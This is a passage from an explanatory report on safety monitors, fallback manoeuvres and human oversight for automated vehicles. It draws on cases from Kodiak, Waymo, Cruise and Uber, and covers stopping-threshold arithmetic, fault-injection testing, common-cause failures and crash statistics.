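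A system at top speed may therefore have to recognise a problem more than 500 metres in advance. This is easy at the end of a motorway, because the map shows where that is, and the regulation requires the takeover request to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. It is much harder with a bank of fog that the cameras detect 200 metres ahead. For unexpected events, the system only has to make the request as soon as it detects them, so the car may enter the fog before the driver has taken over. The 10 seconds are useful only if the system can keep driving safely, or slow down enough, until they have passed.

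### Kodiak's normal and fallback paths

A driverless truck has nobody in the cab to take over, and a failure may disable the computer that would plan the stop, so Kodiak's trucks plan it in advance. According to Duvallet, the truck's planner produces a normal path and a fallback path that leads to a controlled stop in a safe place. The controller follows the normal path until the health monitors report a serious fault, then switches to the fallback.

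The controller runs on a separate safety computer called the Actuation Control Engine (ACE), and each truck has two ACEs. Kodiak Robotics claims that an ACE can carry out the fallback without input from the main computer, and that losing the connection to the main computer is enough to trigger the fallback.

The fallback path has to be up to date. A truck at 65 mph travels 29 metres per second, so a five-second-old path might lead to a part of the shoulder the truck has already passed. If the planner renews the main path and the fallback every cycle, ten times a second, the fallback is never more than about 3 metres out of date when a fault occurs.

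After that, the path can become outdated. A truck braking gently at 2 m/s² from 65 mph takes about 15 seconds and 210 metres to stop. During that time, a driver with a flat tyre could pull onto the shoulder where the truck is heading. A truck with working sensors and a working planner could change its path, but a safety computer that had lost contact with both could only follow the old one, unless it could detect obstacles itself.

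Kodiak demonstrated the method on a highway in 2022. The Drive's *This Driverless Semi-Truck Parks Itself If Systems Fail* describes a video of the truck travelling at 65 mph in the right-hand lane. Someone in the cab, but not at the wheel, cuts a cable to simulate losing communication with the main computer. The truck then moves onto the shoulder and brakes.

The demonstration supports the claim that the truck can stop without its main computer, but the conditions were favourable. A cut cable is one of the easiest faults to detect because the messages stop. The truck was also already next to the shoulder. From a middle lane, it would have had to cross another lane first. Duvallet writes that the company also injects faults on a test track, including on curves and near objects, and runs large-scale simulations of fallbacks, but he gives no success rates.

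Kodiak's chief executive told The Drive that on a road without a shoulder, the truck would pull over as far as it could while avoiding parked cars and overhanging trees. If it couldn't pull over at all, it would switch on its hazard lights and keep looking for another way off the road.

Different faults also require different responses. In a later test, Kodiak burst a truck's front tyre on the driver's side, and the truck stopped in its lane, according to Robotics 24/7. A lane change would have put more sideways load on the damaged front axle. A developer needs a table that links each fault to a response, and an error in that table can make the vehicle respond dangerously to a fault it detected correctly.

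### The Waymo that detected the flood and drove on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo told NHTSA in a filing that the vehicle "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept the car into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

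The same day, Waymo restricted its operations at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. On 24 April, its Safety Board reviewed the problem and decided on a recall. The filing, submitted on 6 May, covers all 3,791 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems that could operate without a driver. It describes the defect as occurring only on higher-speed roads.

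This vehicle's perception software detected the water and flagged that the road might be impassable, early enough for the car to slow down. The failure came afterwards, when the system treated slowing down as a sufficient response. A better camera or a more sensitive water detector wouldn't necessarily have changed the outcome.

Slowing down for water instead of stopping can be reasonable. Most water on a road is shallow, and a robotaxi that stopped for every large puddle would block traffic for much of a rainy day. On a fast road, a sudden stop is also more likely to cause a rear-end collision. Because the defect concerned only higher-speed roads, Waymo's software may have given that risk too much weight relative to the risk from the water. This is a guess, since Waymo left the field for the cause blank.

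Waymo's interim repair narrowed the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from roads that might flood. The filing mentions no change to what a vehicle does once it has detected deep water, so a flood that Waymo didn't expect could presumably have led to the same response. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final repair, which was still in development.

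Earlier, on 4 April, crews in San Antonio had to pull another empty Waymo out of high water, WPXI reports. The filing's chronology begins on 20 April and doesn't mention this incident, so it is unclear whether that vehicle also detected the water.

A vehicle can also begin the right response and end it too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, describes robotaxis that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights. In some circumstances, they then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. Children may be crossing the road then, so stopping only at first doesn't remove the danger.

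### The Cruise vehicle that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

The vehicle in San Antonio did not stop when it should have. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco stopped but then moved again when it should have stayed where it was. It had no passengers and belonged to Cruise, then the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors. A human-driven Nissan had hit a pedestrian in the next lane and thrown her into the robotaxi's path.

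*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses two reports commissioned by Cruise, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent, to reconstruct what followed. Times in the table are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi commands steering and braking |
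| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the vehicle |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip puts the vehicle into a degraded mode |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

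The robotaxi stopped for only a twentieth of a second, then moved again because its software was programmed to seek a minimal risk condition, which after a side impact meant leaving the traffic lane. That would have been reasonable if the collision had only scraped a door, but the vehicle had correctly detected a collision and misjudged its type. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the vehicle had misjudged where the pedestrian was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

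Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so this was another functional insufficiency, like the Uber crash in Tempe. A left-side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

A much simpler monitor cut the manoeuvre short. The trapped pedestrian made the left front wheel spin, and the vehicle detected a mismatch between its expected and actual motion. It then entered a degraded mode and stopped. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The monitor did not check for people, and the vehicle never detected that somebody was underneath. The check helped because the trapped body happened to affect how the wheel and the car moved.

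Koopman argues that the vehicle should have waited briefly for remote assistance before moving. The remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. He also argues that after a collision a vehicle should locate every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone who might be underneath it, before it moves.

One reason to move quickly after a crash is that a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another. Cruise had also already faced heavy criticism for robotaxis that blocked streets, and Koopman suggests, without direct evidence, that this may have influenced the design. Still, a wait of ten or twenty seconds on a street with a 25 mph limit would have inconvenienced other drivers very little.

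His reconstruction is limited because Cruise paid for both reports it draws on, and the published Exponent report is heavily redacted in places. Koopman recommends assuming that the reports present the company as favourably as possible. However, the sequence of stopping, pulling over and dragging isn't in doubt, and it reflects badly on Cruise.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

Waiting for a person has its own dangers when hundreds of vehicles do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a vehicle may sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go.

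Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the outage. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests. A backlog built up, and some vehicles waited in already congested streets.

San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. This is probably the number of stops rather than vehicles. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites Waymo data on nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and one vehicle may have stopped several times. That is roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some stops may have happened elsewhere.

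Staff or first responders had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. According to SFCTA, at least three robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its vehicles to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

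Each request for confirmation may have been sensible on its own. If one robotaxi waits two minutes for an answer at a broken traffic light, a few drivers lose two minutes. But the power cut affected hundreds of junctions at once, so the requests came together and each vehicle waited longer. Some robotaxis also blocked others. A blocked vehicle can't move even after a remote worker has answered its request, so the order in which workers answer matters as well as the number of workers.

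Smith uses the event in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* to argue that the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. He considers a vehicle Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a proper stopping place while it waits for help. If it just pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, Level 3 is arguably more accurate, even though nobody is in the driver's seat.

Waymo responded by giving its vehicles more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests to remote workers, but vehicles will sometimes cross where they would previously have sent one. The benefit therefore depends on how often the workers' answers had prevented a mistake, which Waymo hasn't published.

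### A threshold for stopping

All these cases involve weighing one danger against another. A simple rule is to stop when:

p × H > S

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm that stopping would avoid if the danger is real, and S is the expected harm of stopping. Dividing both sides by H gives the threshold, p > S ÷ H. Taylor and colleagues proposed a rule of the same form for deciding whether to keep a doubtful detection.

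Suppose a monitor warns that the car may no longer be detecting obstacles ahead. The numbers here are illustrative, with the harm of a serious collision on a city street set at 100.

On a quiet street, a car that stops in its lane might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of another car hitting it. That collision would be slow, with a harm of 50, so its expected harm is 0.005. Delays to other people might add another 0.005, giving S = 0.01. If stopping would avoid a harm of 100, the threshold is 0.01 ÷ 100, or 1 in 10,000, so the car should stop even if the alarm is almost certainly false.

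On a motorway, a car stopped in a live lane might have a 1 in 100 chance of a collision with a harm of 200, so S = 2. Hitting an obstacle at motorway speed would also be worse, so H = 200. The threshold is 2 ÷ 200, or 1%, so the same alarm has to be a hundred times more likely to be real before stopping in the lane is better than driving on.

But the car on the motorway has other options. Suppose slowing down avoids 60% of the harm from the possible obstacle and creates an expected harm of 0.1, because of the faster traffic behind. Pulling onto the shoulder creates an expected harm of 0.2 and avoids only 90% of the harm from the obstacle, because the car has to drive a little further to get there. The expected harm of each response is the harm it fails to avoid, multiplied by p, plus the harm it creates.

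| Probability that the danger is real | Continue | Slow down | Pull over | Stop in lane | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 2.0 | Continue |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 2.0 | Slow down |
| 1% | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.0 | Pull over |
| 20% | 40 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 | Stop in lane |

When a shoulder is available, stopping in the lane is the best choice only if p exceeds 9%, rather than 1%. Pulling over already avoids 90% of the harm, so the danger has to be much more likely to justify the extra risk of stopping in the lane to avoid the remaining 10%. The threshold falls again if there is no shoulder or the car can't tell whether the shoulder is free.

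After the Cruise collision, the car had already stopped, so the choice was whether to move. Suppose that staying in the lane for another 20 seconds had an expected harm of 0.1, ten times as much as on the quiet street, and that driving over a trapped person had a harm of 100. The car should then have waited if the chance that someone was underneath was more than 1 in 1,000. The real chance was far higher, because the car had just braked for an object it treated as a possible pedestrian and then hit it.

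Here, p must be the probability that the danger is real given the alarm. In the earlier example of a rare danger, that was about one in 1,900, or 0.05%. Under the rule, the car would stop for every one of those alarms on the quiet street. With a false alarm every 10 seconds, it would hardly move. S therefore has to account for repeated stops, so developers can't set it by considering one alarm at a time.

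They also can't set it by considering one vehicle at a time. A robotaxi that blocks a lane for two minutes may do almost no harm on an ordinary day, but during the power cut the same stop could hold up an ambulance, because other robotaxis had already blocked the way around it. The vehicle can't calculate that harm from its own sensors. It would need a count of the other vehicles stopped nearby, which the operator would have to send while the network was still working.

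## How well the monitors themselves can be measured

The rule for stopping needs a value for p, the probability that a danger is real given an alarm. Developers can calculate p only if they know how often the monitor misses real dangers and how often it raises false alarms. They can count false alarms fairly easily by reviewing each alarm. Misses are harder to count because the monitor doesn't record them, so developers need some other way to know that the danger was there.

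### Fault injection

One way to measure a monitor is fault injection, in which engineers cause faults deliberately. Because they know what went wrong and when, they can count the misses and time the alarms. If they freeze a camera's image 300 times and the monitor raises an alarm for 297 of them, it has missed 1% of those faults.

Even a modest error in this measurement can matter. Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues, in *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*, give a formula for two channels that can each do the same job, with diagnostics that should disconnect whichever one fails:

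Probability that the pair works = R² + 2cR(1 − R)

Here R is the probability that one channel works throughout a given period, and c is the diagnostic coverage. The formula assumes the two channels fail independently. If R is 99% and the diagnostics catch every fault, the pair fails in 1 of 10,000 periods. At 99% coverage it fails in about 3 of 10,000, and at 90% in about 21. A developer who believed the coverage was 99% when it was 90% would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of seven.

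A monitor's measured coverage depends on which faults engineers inject. *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. Several weeks of random fault injection found no fault that endangered the car. A program that predicted which faults would be dangerous at which moments then found 561 in less than four hours.

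Random faults are often harmless because the software recalculates everything many times a second, so the next cycle may replace a single wrong value. But the same wrong value can cause a crash when the car has little room to spare. A monitor could therefore catch 99% of random faults and still miss most of the dangerous ones. Testing it on the 561 faults wouldn't give a fair miss rate either, because the researchers selected them for being dangerous, not for how often they occur on the road. The software they tested is long out of date, but engineers testing monitors still have to decide which faults to inject.

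Functional insufficiencies are harder to inject than broken parts. An engineer can delete a pedestrian from the list of detected objects and see whether the monitor reacts, much as the Intel Labs researchers added position errors to correct lists, but this may make the test too easy. If the pedestrian is in clear view, a lidar check will probably find her. On the road, perception is more likely to miss someone half hidden behind a van, whom the lidar may also have trouble detecting.

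### Simulation and track tests

A simulator can include the van, repeat the scene in darkness, rain and fog without endangering anyone, and supply the correct list of objects, which a real car lacks. Waymo used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are for the driving as a whole, and the software may have avoided most of the crashes without any monitor raising an alarm.

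To measure a monitor in simulation, engineers also need sensor data that is realistic in the features the monitor uses. Many simulators create fog by reducing contrast with distance, using a formula like Koschmieder's law. A monitor that estimates visibility from the same formula shares the simulator's simplification, so it could do extremely well in this test and badly in real fog, which comes in patches and glows around headlights.

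Engineers can replace parts of the simulation with real equipment. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, a real brake controller or computer exchanges signals with a simulated vehicle, so the test includes that equipment's real delays and electrical behaviour. Waymo combines such tests with closed-course driving to check its brakes and steering with and without faults. A track test adds real tyres, real sensors and a real road surface. It can show that an alarm arrives in time for the vehicle to stop, as Kodiak's cut-cable test did. But each run takes a lot of work, so engineers usually do only a few.

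### Three hundred failures without a miss

How many runs are enough? If a monitor misses a share m of failures, the probability that it catches all of n independent failures is (1 − m)ⁿ. For a 1% miss rate and 300 failures, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A monitor that catches all 300 is therefore unlikely to have a miss rate above 1%. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three:

Upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ n

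If a monitor catches all 20 failures in a set of track tests, the result shows with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 15%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 failures without a miss. With 300 failures, the limit is 1% if the monitor catches them all and about 1.6% if it misses one.

The rule works only if the failures are independent of each other and occur in the same proportions as on the road. Both conditions are hard to meet. Three hundred images from one foggy afternoon may amount to little more than one test, because a monitor that misses a failure in one image may also miss it in the next.

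Matching the proportions of different failures on the road is at least as difficult. Suppose engineers cut a cable 280 times and freeze a camera image 20 times, and the monitor catches everything. They might claim a miss rate below 1%. But if half of the failures on the road are frozen images, that claim is too strong, because 20 tests only support a miss rate below about 14% for frozen images. A monitor that misses 10% of frozen images and no cut cables would miss 5% of failures on the road, and it would still have a 12% chance of passing all 300 tests. Running more tests also doesn't cover kinds of failure that the engineers didn't think of.

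A large fleet could supply real failures in the right proportions. If the driving software fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, 4,000 robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day would have about 300 failures in 75 days. The developer would still have to find the failures the monitor missed. People, or slower and more powerful software, could review a random sample of recordings, but they would need to review about 10,000 hours to find each failure. The developer might also change the driving software before the reviewers finished, and the new version could fail in different ways.

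### Takeovers by test drivers

Test drivers can notice some of these failures as they happen. California requires companies to report takeovers during testing, officially called disengagements, in which either the driver or the system ends automated driving. These reports may give a rough measure of how well monitors work, if takeovers the system requests are counted as correct alarms and those the driver starts without a request are counted as misses.

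*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee et al., 2018), an early analysis of the reports, covered 5,328 takeovers in about 1.1 million miles, or one every 210 miles. It attributed 64% of them to the machine learning system, which had either made a mistake or decided too late. A check on wiring or computers would therefore not detect most of the problems behind the takeovers.

Forrai and colleagues analysed a later set of reports, apparently from 2022. Test drivers started 89% of the takeovers and the system started the other 11%. The most common cause, with 1,507 cases, was an error in predicting what other road users would do. Perception monitors may not detect such an error, because the software may locate every object correctly and still predict that a car will wait when it is about to pull out.

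Test drivers often take over as a precaution, so the monitors didn't necessarily miss a danger in each of the 89% of takeovers that drivers started. Suppose there are 1,000 takeovers. The system requests 110 of them, and 100 of those requests concern real dangers. The drivers start the other 890, of which perhaps only 90 would have ended badly, and in 20 of those 90 the monitor would have raised an alarm a second later. The monitor would then have missed 70 of 190 dangers, or 37%. These numbers are invented, and the reports don't contain the information needed to replace them with real ones. The reports also leave out any danger that both the driver and the monitor overlooked.

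Companies also seem to differ in what they count. In the reports that Forrai and colleagues analysed, Apple had one takeover every 21 miles, Waymo one every 17,060 and Cruise one every 95,901. These rates don't measure how safe the cars are, because differences in routes, in the drivers' instructions and in the companies' judgements about which takeovers to report probably explain much of the gap. A company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would make its tests more dangerous.

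Waymo's 2020 account of its methods describes a better use of takeovers, in which the company simulates what the car would have done if the test driver hadn't intervened. This can separate precautionary takeovers from those that averted real danger, and engineers can check whether the monitor would have raised an alarm in time. But the result depends on how the simulator moves the other road users. If simulated cyclists always swerve out of the way, the company will count too few dangers.

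### When the system and its monitor fail together

Engineers who can't measure rare misses directly may try to calculate their rate from how often the driving software fails and what share of failures the monitor misses. For example, suppose the software fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of failures. If the misses are unrelated to the causes of the failures, one failure in a million hours goes unnoticed.

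Now suppose that 10% of the failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as fog in front of a camera that both of them use. The monitor always misses these common-cause failures, and it misses 1% of the rest:

Share missed = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109

A failure now goes unnoticed about once every 92,000 hours, about eleven times as often as before. In a fleet that drives 14.6 million hours a year, unnoticed failures rise from about 15 a year to about 160. The table gives the rate per million hours under other assumptions.

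| Share of failures with a common cause | Monitor misses 1% of the rest | Monitor misses 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 10.1 |

In the bottom row, making the monitor ten times better at catching ordinary failures reduces the total by only 7%. Giving the monitor a different sensor would help more. Fault injection might not reveal this, because if the engineers inject only failures without a common cause, they will measure a miss rate of 1% in every row of the first column.

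### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

One possible remedy is to have a separate team write the monitor, in the hope that different people will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

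The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, roughly ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently. On some inputs, as many as eight failed together.

Supporters of multi-version software, particularly Algirdas Avižienis and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that the students in the experiment had not followed a rigorous enough development process to represent the method. Knight and Leveson pointed out in a 1990 reply that they had tested only whether the programs failed independently. A second program can still prevent many failures when the two don't fail independently, but engineers can't multiply the two failure rates to get the failure rate of the pair.

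Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* explains an idea dating to Eckhardt and Lee in 1985, that some situations are harder than others for every program. Suppose 99% of situations are easy, and the driving software and the monitor each fail in 0.1% of them. The other 1% are hard, and each fails in half of those. Overall, each fails in about 0.6% of situations, so multiplying the rates predicts about 36 joint failures in a million situations. But both fail in a quarter of the hard situations, which alone gives 2,500 joint failures in a million situations overall. Multiplying the overall rates therefore underestimates joint failures by a factor of about 70, even though the two fail independently within each group.

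This is also a reason to choose a monitor that tends to fail in different situations from the system it checks. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to channels that differ in which inputs they handle poorly. In principle, two such channels can fail together even less often than independence would predict. Camera and lidar partly fit this description, because darkness affects the camera much more. Two neural networks with the same training data are a worse choice, since they may fail on many of the same inputs.

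### A checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to avoid estimating how much two channels have in common. Channel A is a complex program that presumably contains faults. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain none. In the basic case, either channel can bring the system to a safe state, so the system fails only if both channels fail.

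If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, the most pessimistic assumption is that it fails every time A does. This gives an upper limit:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Engineers can multiply the probability that A fails by the probability that B is imperfect, because whether B contains a fault doesn't depend on the situation the car meets. They can't multiply the failure rates of A and B, because fog could make A and an imperfect B fail at the same moment.

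For instance, if A fails in one of 10,000 situations and engineers are 99% sure that B is perfect, the limit is one in a million. This is the same number as in the first monitor example, but here the 1% is the engineers' doubt about whether B is perfect, not the share of failures that B misses. If B has a fault, every vehicle in the fleet has it too, and the true failure rate could be as high as one in 10,000. The engineers also need good grounds for being 99% sure, such as a mathematical proof that B meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong.

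The assumption that a machine has a safe state to fall back on fits some machines better than cars. A reactor can usually shut down safely, but a car that stops in a motorway lane is still in danger. A monitor that never misses a problem can also brake unnecessarily, so Littlewood and Rushby extended their analysis to cover unwanted actions by the monitor.

The argument doesn't carry over to learned perception monitors. The neural networks described earlier all missed some dangers in tests, so nobody can plausibly claim they might be perfect. The probability that B is imperfect is then practically 100%, and the limit is A's own failure rate. The monitor may still prevent many crashes, but the developer has to demonstrate this with test data, which brings back the problem of common causes. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and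 colleagues relax the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which fails extremely rarely, but a monitor that misses one danger in twenty falls far short of that too.

A path checker that applies a formula for the safe following distance is a much better candidate, because engineers may be able to prove it correct. But the proof wouldn't cover a pedestrian missing from the checker's list of objects. Engineers can calculate which obstacles the simple lidar detector in *Synergistic Simplex* is certain to find if the lidar works. A developer could reasonably argue that such a detector may be perfect for solid obstacles above a certain size in clear air, but would need other evidence for small objects, fog and a dirty sensor.

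### Waymo's crash record

Crash statistics avoid many of these problems because they come from real traffic, where hard situations occur at their natural frequency. Waymo's September 2026 update covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through the end of June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares Waymo's crashes per million miles with the company's estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

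| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

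Their method is subjective, as they acknowledge, and many of the descriptions lack detail. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because the 68% includes crashes without injuries.

The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adds an estimate for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland, and don't add such an estimate. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is below both benchmarks, by 90% for its own and 47% for the lower one. The 47% figure is only rough, because the two studies cover different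 years and define injury crashes differently.

Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes them right for estimating the effect of replacing average drivers with robotaxis, but they don't show that Waymo's cars drive better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a related criticism, that Waymo's advantage over older cars may come largely from automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites insurance research that also found a large advantage over recent car models, although the insurer Swiss Re did that research with Waymo.

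The record is also weak on fatal crashes. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. At the human rate that Teoh and colleagues found, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes, so one or two more or fewer would change the result considerably. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes.

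Waymo's crash figures also combine many versions of its software. According to Infobae, the latest data release added 50 million miles. If a software update had doubled the rate of injury crashes during those miles, the reported reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from about 85% to 82%. IIHS president David Harkey warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Other companies don't have to publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

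### What crashes reveal about monitors

Even a complete and accurate record of crashes would reveal little about how well the monitors work. One fleet's driving software might fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours, with a monitor that catches 99% of the failures. Another fleet's software might fail once in a million hours, with a monitor that catches nothing. Both fleets would have one unnoticed failure per million hours and could have the same crash rate. The difference between the monitors would matter if both companies expanded to a snowy city where each fleet's software failed once in 1,000 hours. If the first monitor still caught 99% of failures, the first fleet would have 10 unnoticed failures per million hours, and the second would have 1,000.

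Most serious crashes don't involve the monitors in any obvious way. Understanding AI judged that other people were mostly or entirely at fault in 37 of the 41 serious Waymo crashes in 2025 that involved a driving mistake. In 24 of them, another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo.

Rear-end crashes could be evidence of false alarms, because a car that brakes for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind. They account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, nearly half of the total. They are 48% below the human benchmark, a much smaller reduction than the 96% for collisions between vehicles at junctions. The smaller reduction could mean that Waymo's cars sometimes brake unnecessarily, but it could equally mean that even a very good driver can do little about an inattentive one behind. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

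Many monitoring failures don't lead to crashes. A robotaxi that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything, or blocks an ambulance during a power cut, adds miles to the record but no collision. Koopman similarly argues in Infobae's article that summary safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

Waymo uses crash data to check its predictions after a release, not as proof that a new version is safe. *Safe to Deploy* describes the company's twelve criteria for approving a release, partly because Waymo considers no single measure sufficient. The crash record also includes the effect of remote assistance, which Waymo says has been part of its design from the beginning and is part of the reason it could expand safely. Its downloadable data cover miles and crashes, but not how many alarms the monitors raised, how many dangers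 they missed, or how often a remote worker's answer prevented a collision.

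## What human overseers add

Four groups of people oversee automated vehicles: drivers who sit behind the wheel ready to take over, remote workers, company staff who review data from the whole fleet, and investigators and regulators outside the company. The term "human oversight" covers all four, although they see different things and act at very different speeds.

| Overseer | What the person sees | How fast the person can act | Does the vehicle have to call them? |
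|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | The road, the mirrors and how the car moves | Usually within seconds | At Level 2, no. At Level 3, in most cases |
| Remote assistant | Information from one vehicle and a question about it | Seconds, or minutes when many vehicles call at once | In most cases |
| Company staff who review fleet data | Recordings and trends from many vehicles | Days to weeks | No, but they depend on what the vehicles record |
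| Investigators and regulators | Crash reports, complaints, news reports and company documents | Months to years | No |

The last column matters most for self-diagnostics because a person who acts only when the vehicle alerts them can help with problems the monitors detect, but won't be alerted to those the monitors miss.

### Drivers who have to take over

A driver supervising a Level 2 system can notice an error without an alarm. Digital Trends (2026) described a case in which a Tesla driver said FSD had failed to slow down in fog for a railway crossing with a moving train. He swerved at the last moment.

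Researchers have mostly measured how quickly drivers respond to a request to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels about 80 metres. Many of these experiments used urgent warnings in a simulator, and people take longer when nothing seems urgent. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. The 10 seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally allows would have been enough for most but not the slowest. A driver who has started to steer may also need more time to understand what is happening.

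Without an alarm, the driver has to notice the danger first, and attention tends to decline as people get used to automation. In a month-long trial that IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2020, volunteers drove a Volvo that could steer and control its speed. By the end, they were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The trial had only 20 drivers across two car models. Current systems need fewer corrections than that Volvo did, which probably makes it harder to stay alert.

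A driver can add less safety as the automation improves, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a system makes a dangerous error once in 100 hours, someone who drives 300 hours a year sees three errors a year. That driver stays alert and catches 95% of them, so one error gets through every 2,000 hours. If the developer then makes errors a hundred times rarer, the driver sees one about every 33 years, stops paying close attention and catches only 40%. One error now gets through every 16,700 hours, which makes the car and driver together about eight times safer, compared with a hundred times for the system alone.

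### What the NTSB found in Tempe

The operator in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg was paid to watch the road. In its 2019 final report, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make the impact less severe.

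The NTSB also criticised Uber's supervision of the operator. Uber had reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one and seldom reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators. It also had no adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The operator, the company and the state had all failed as overseers, and the car had no operator alert that could have compensated.

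### Drivers asleep in Teslas

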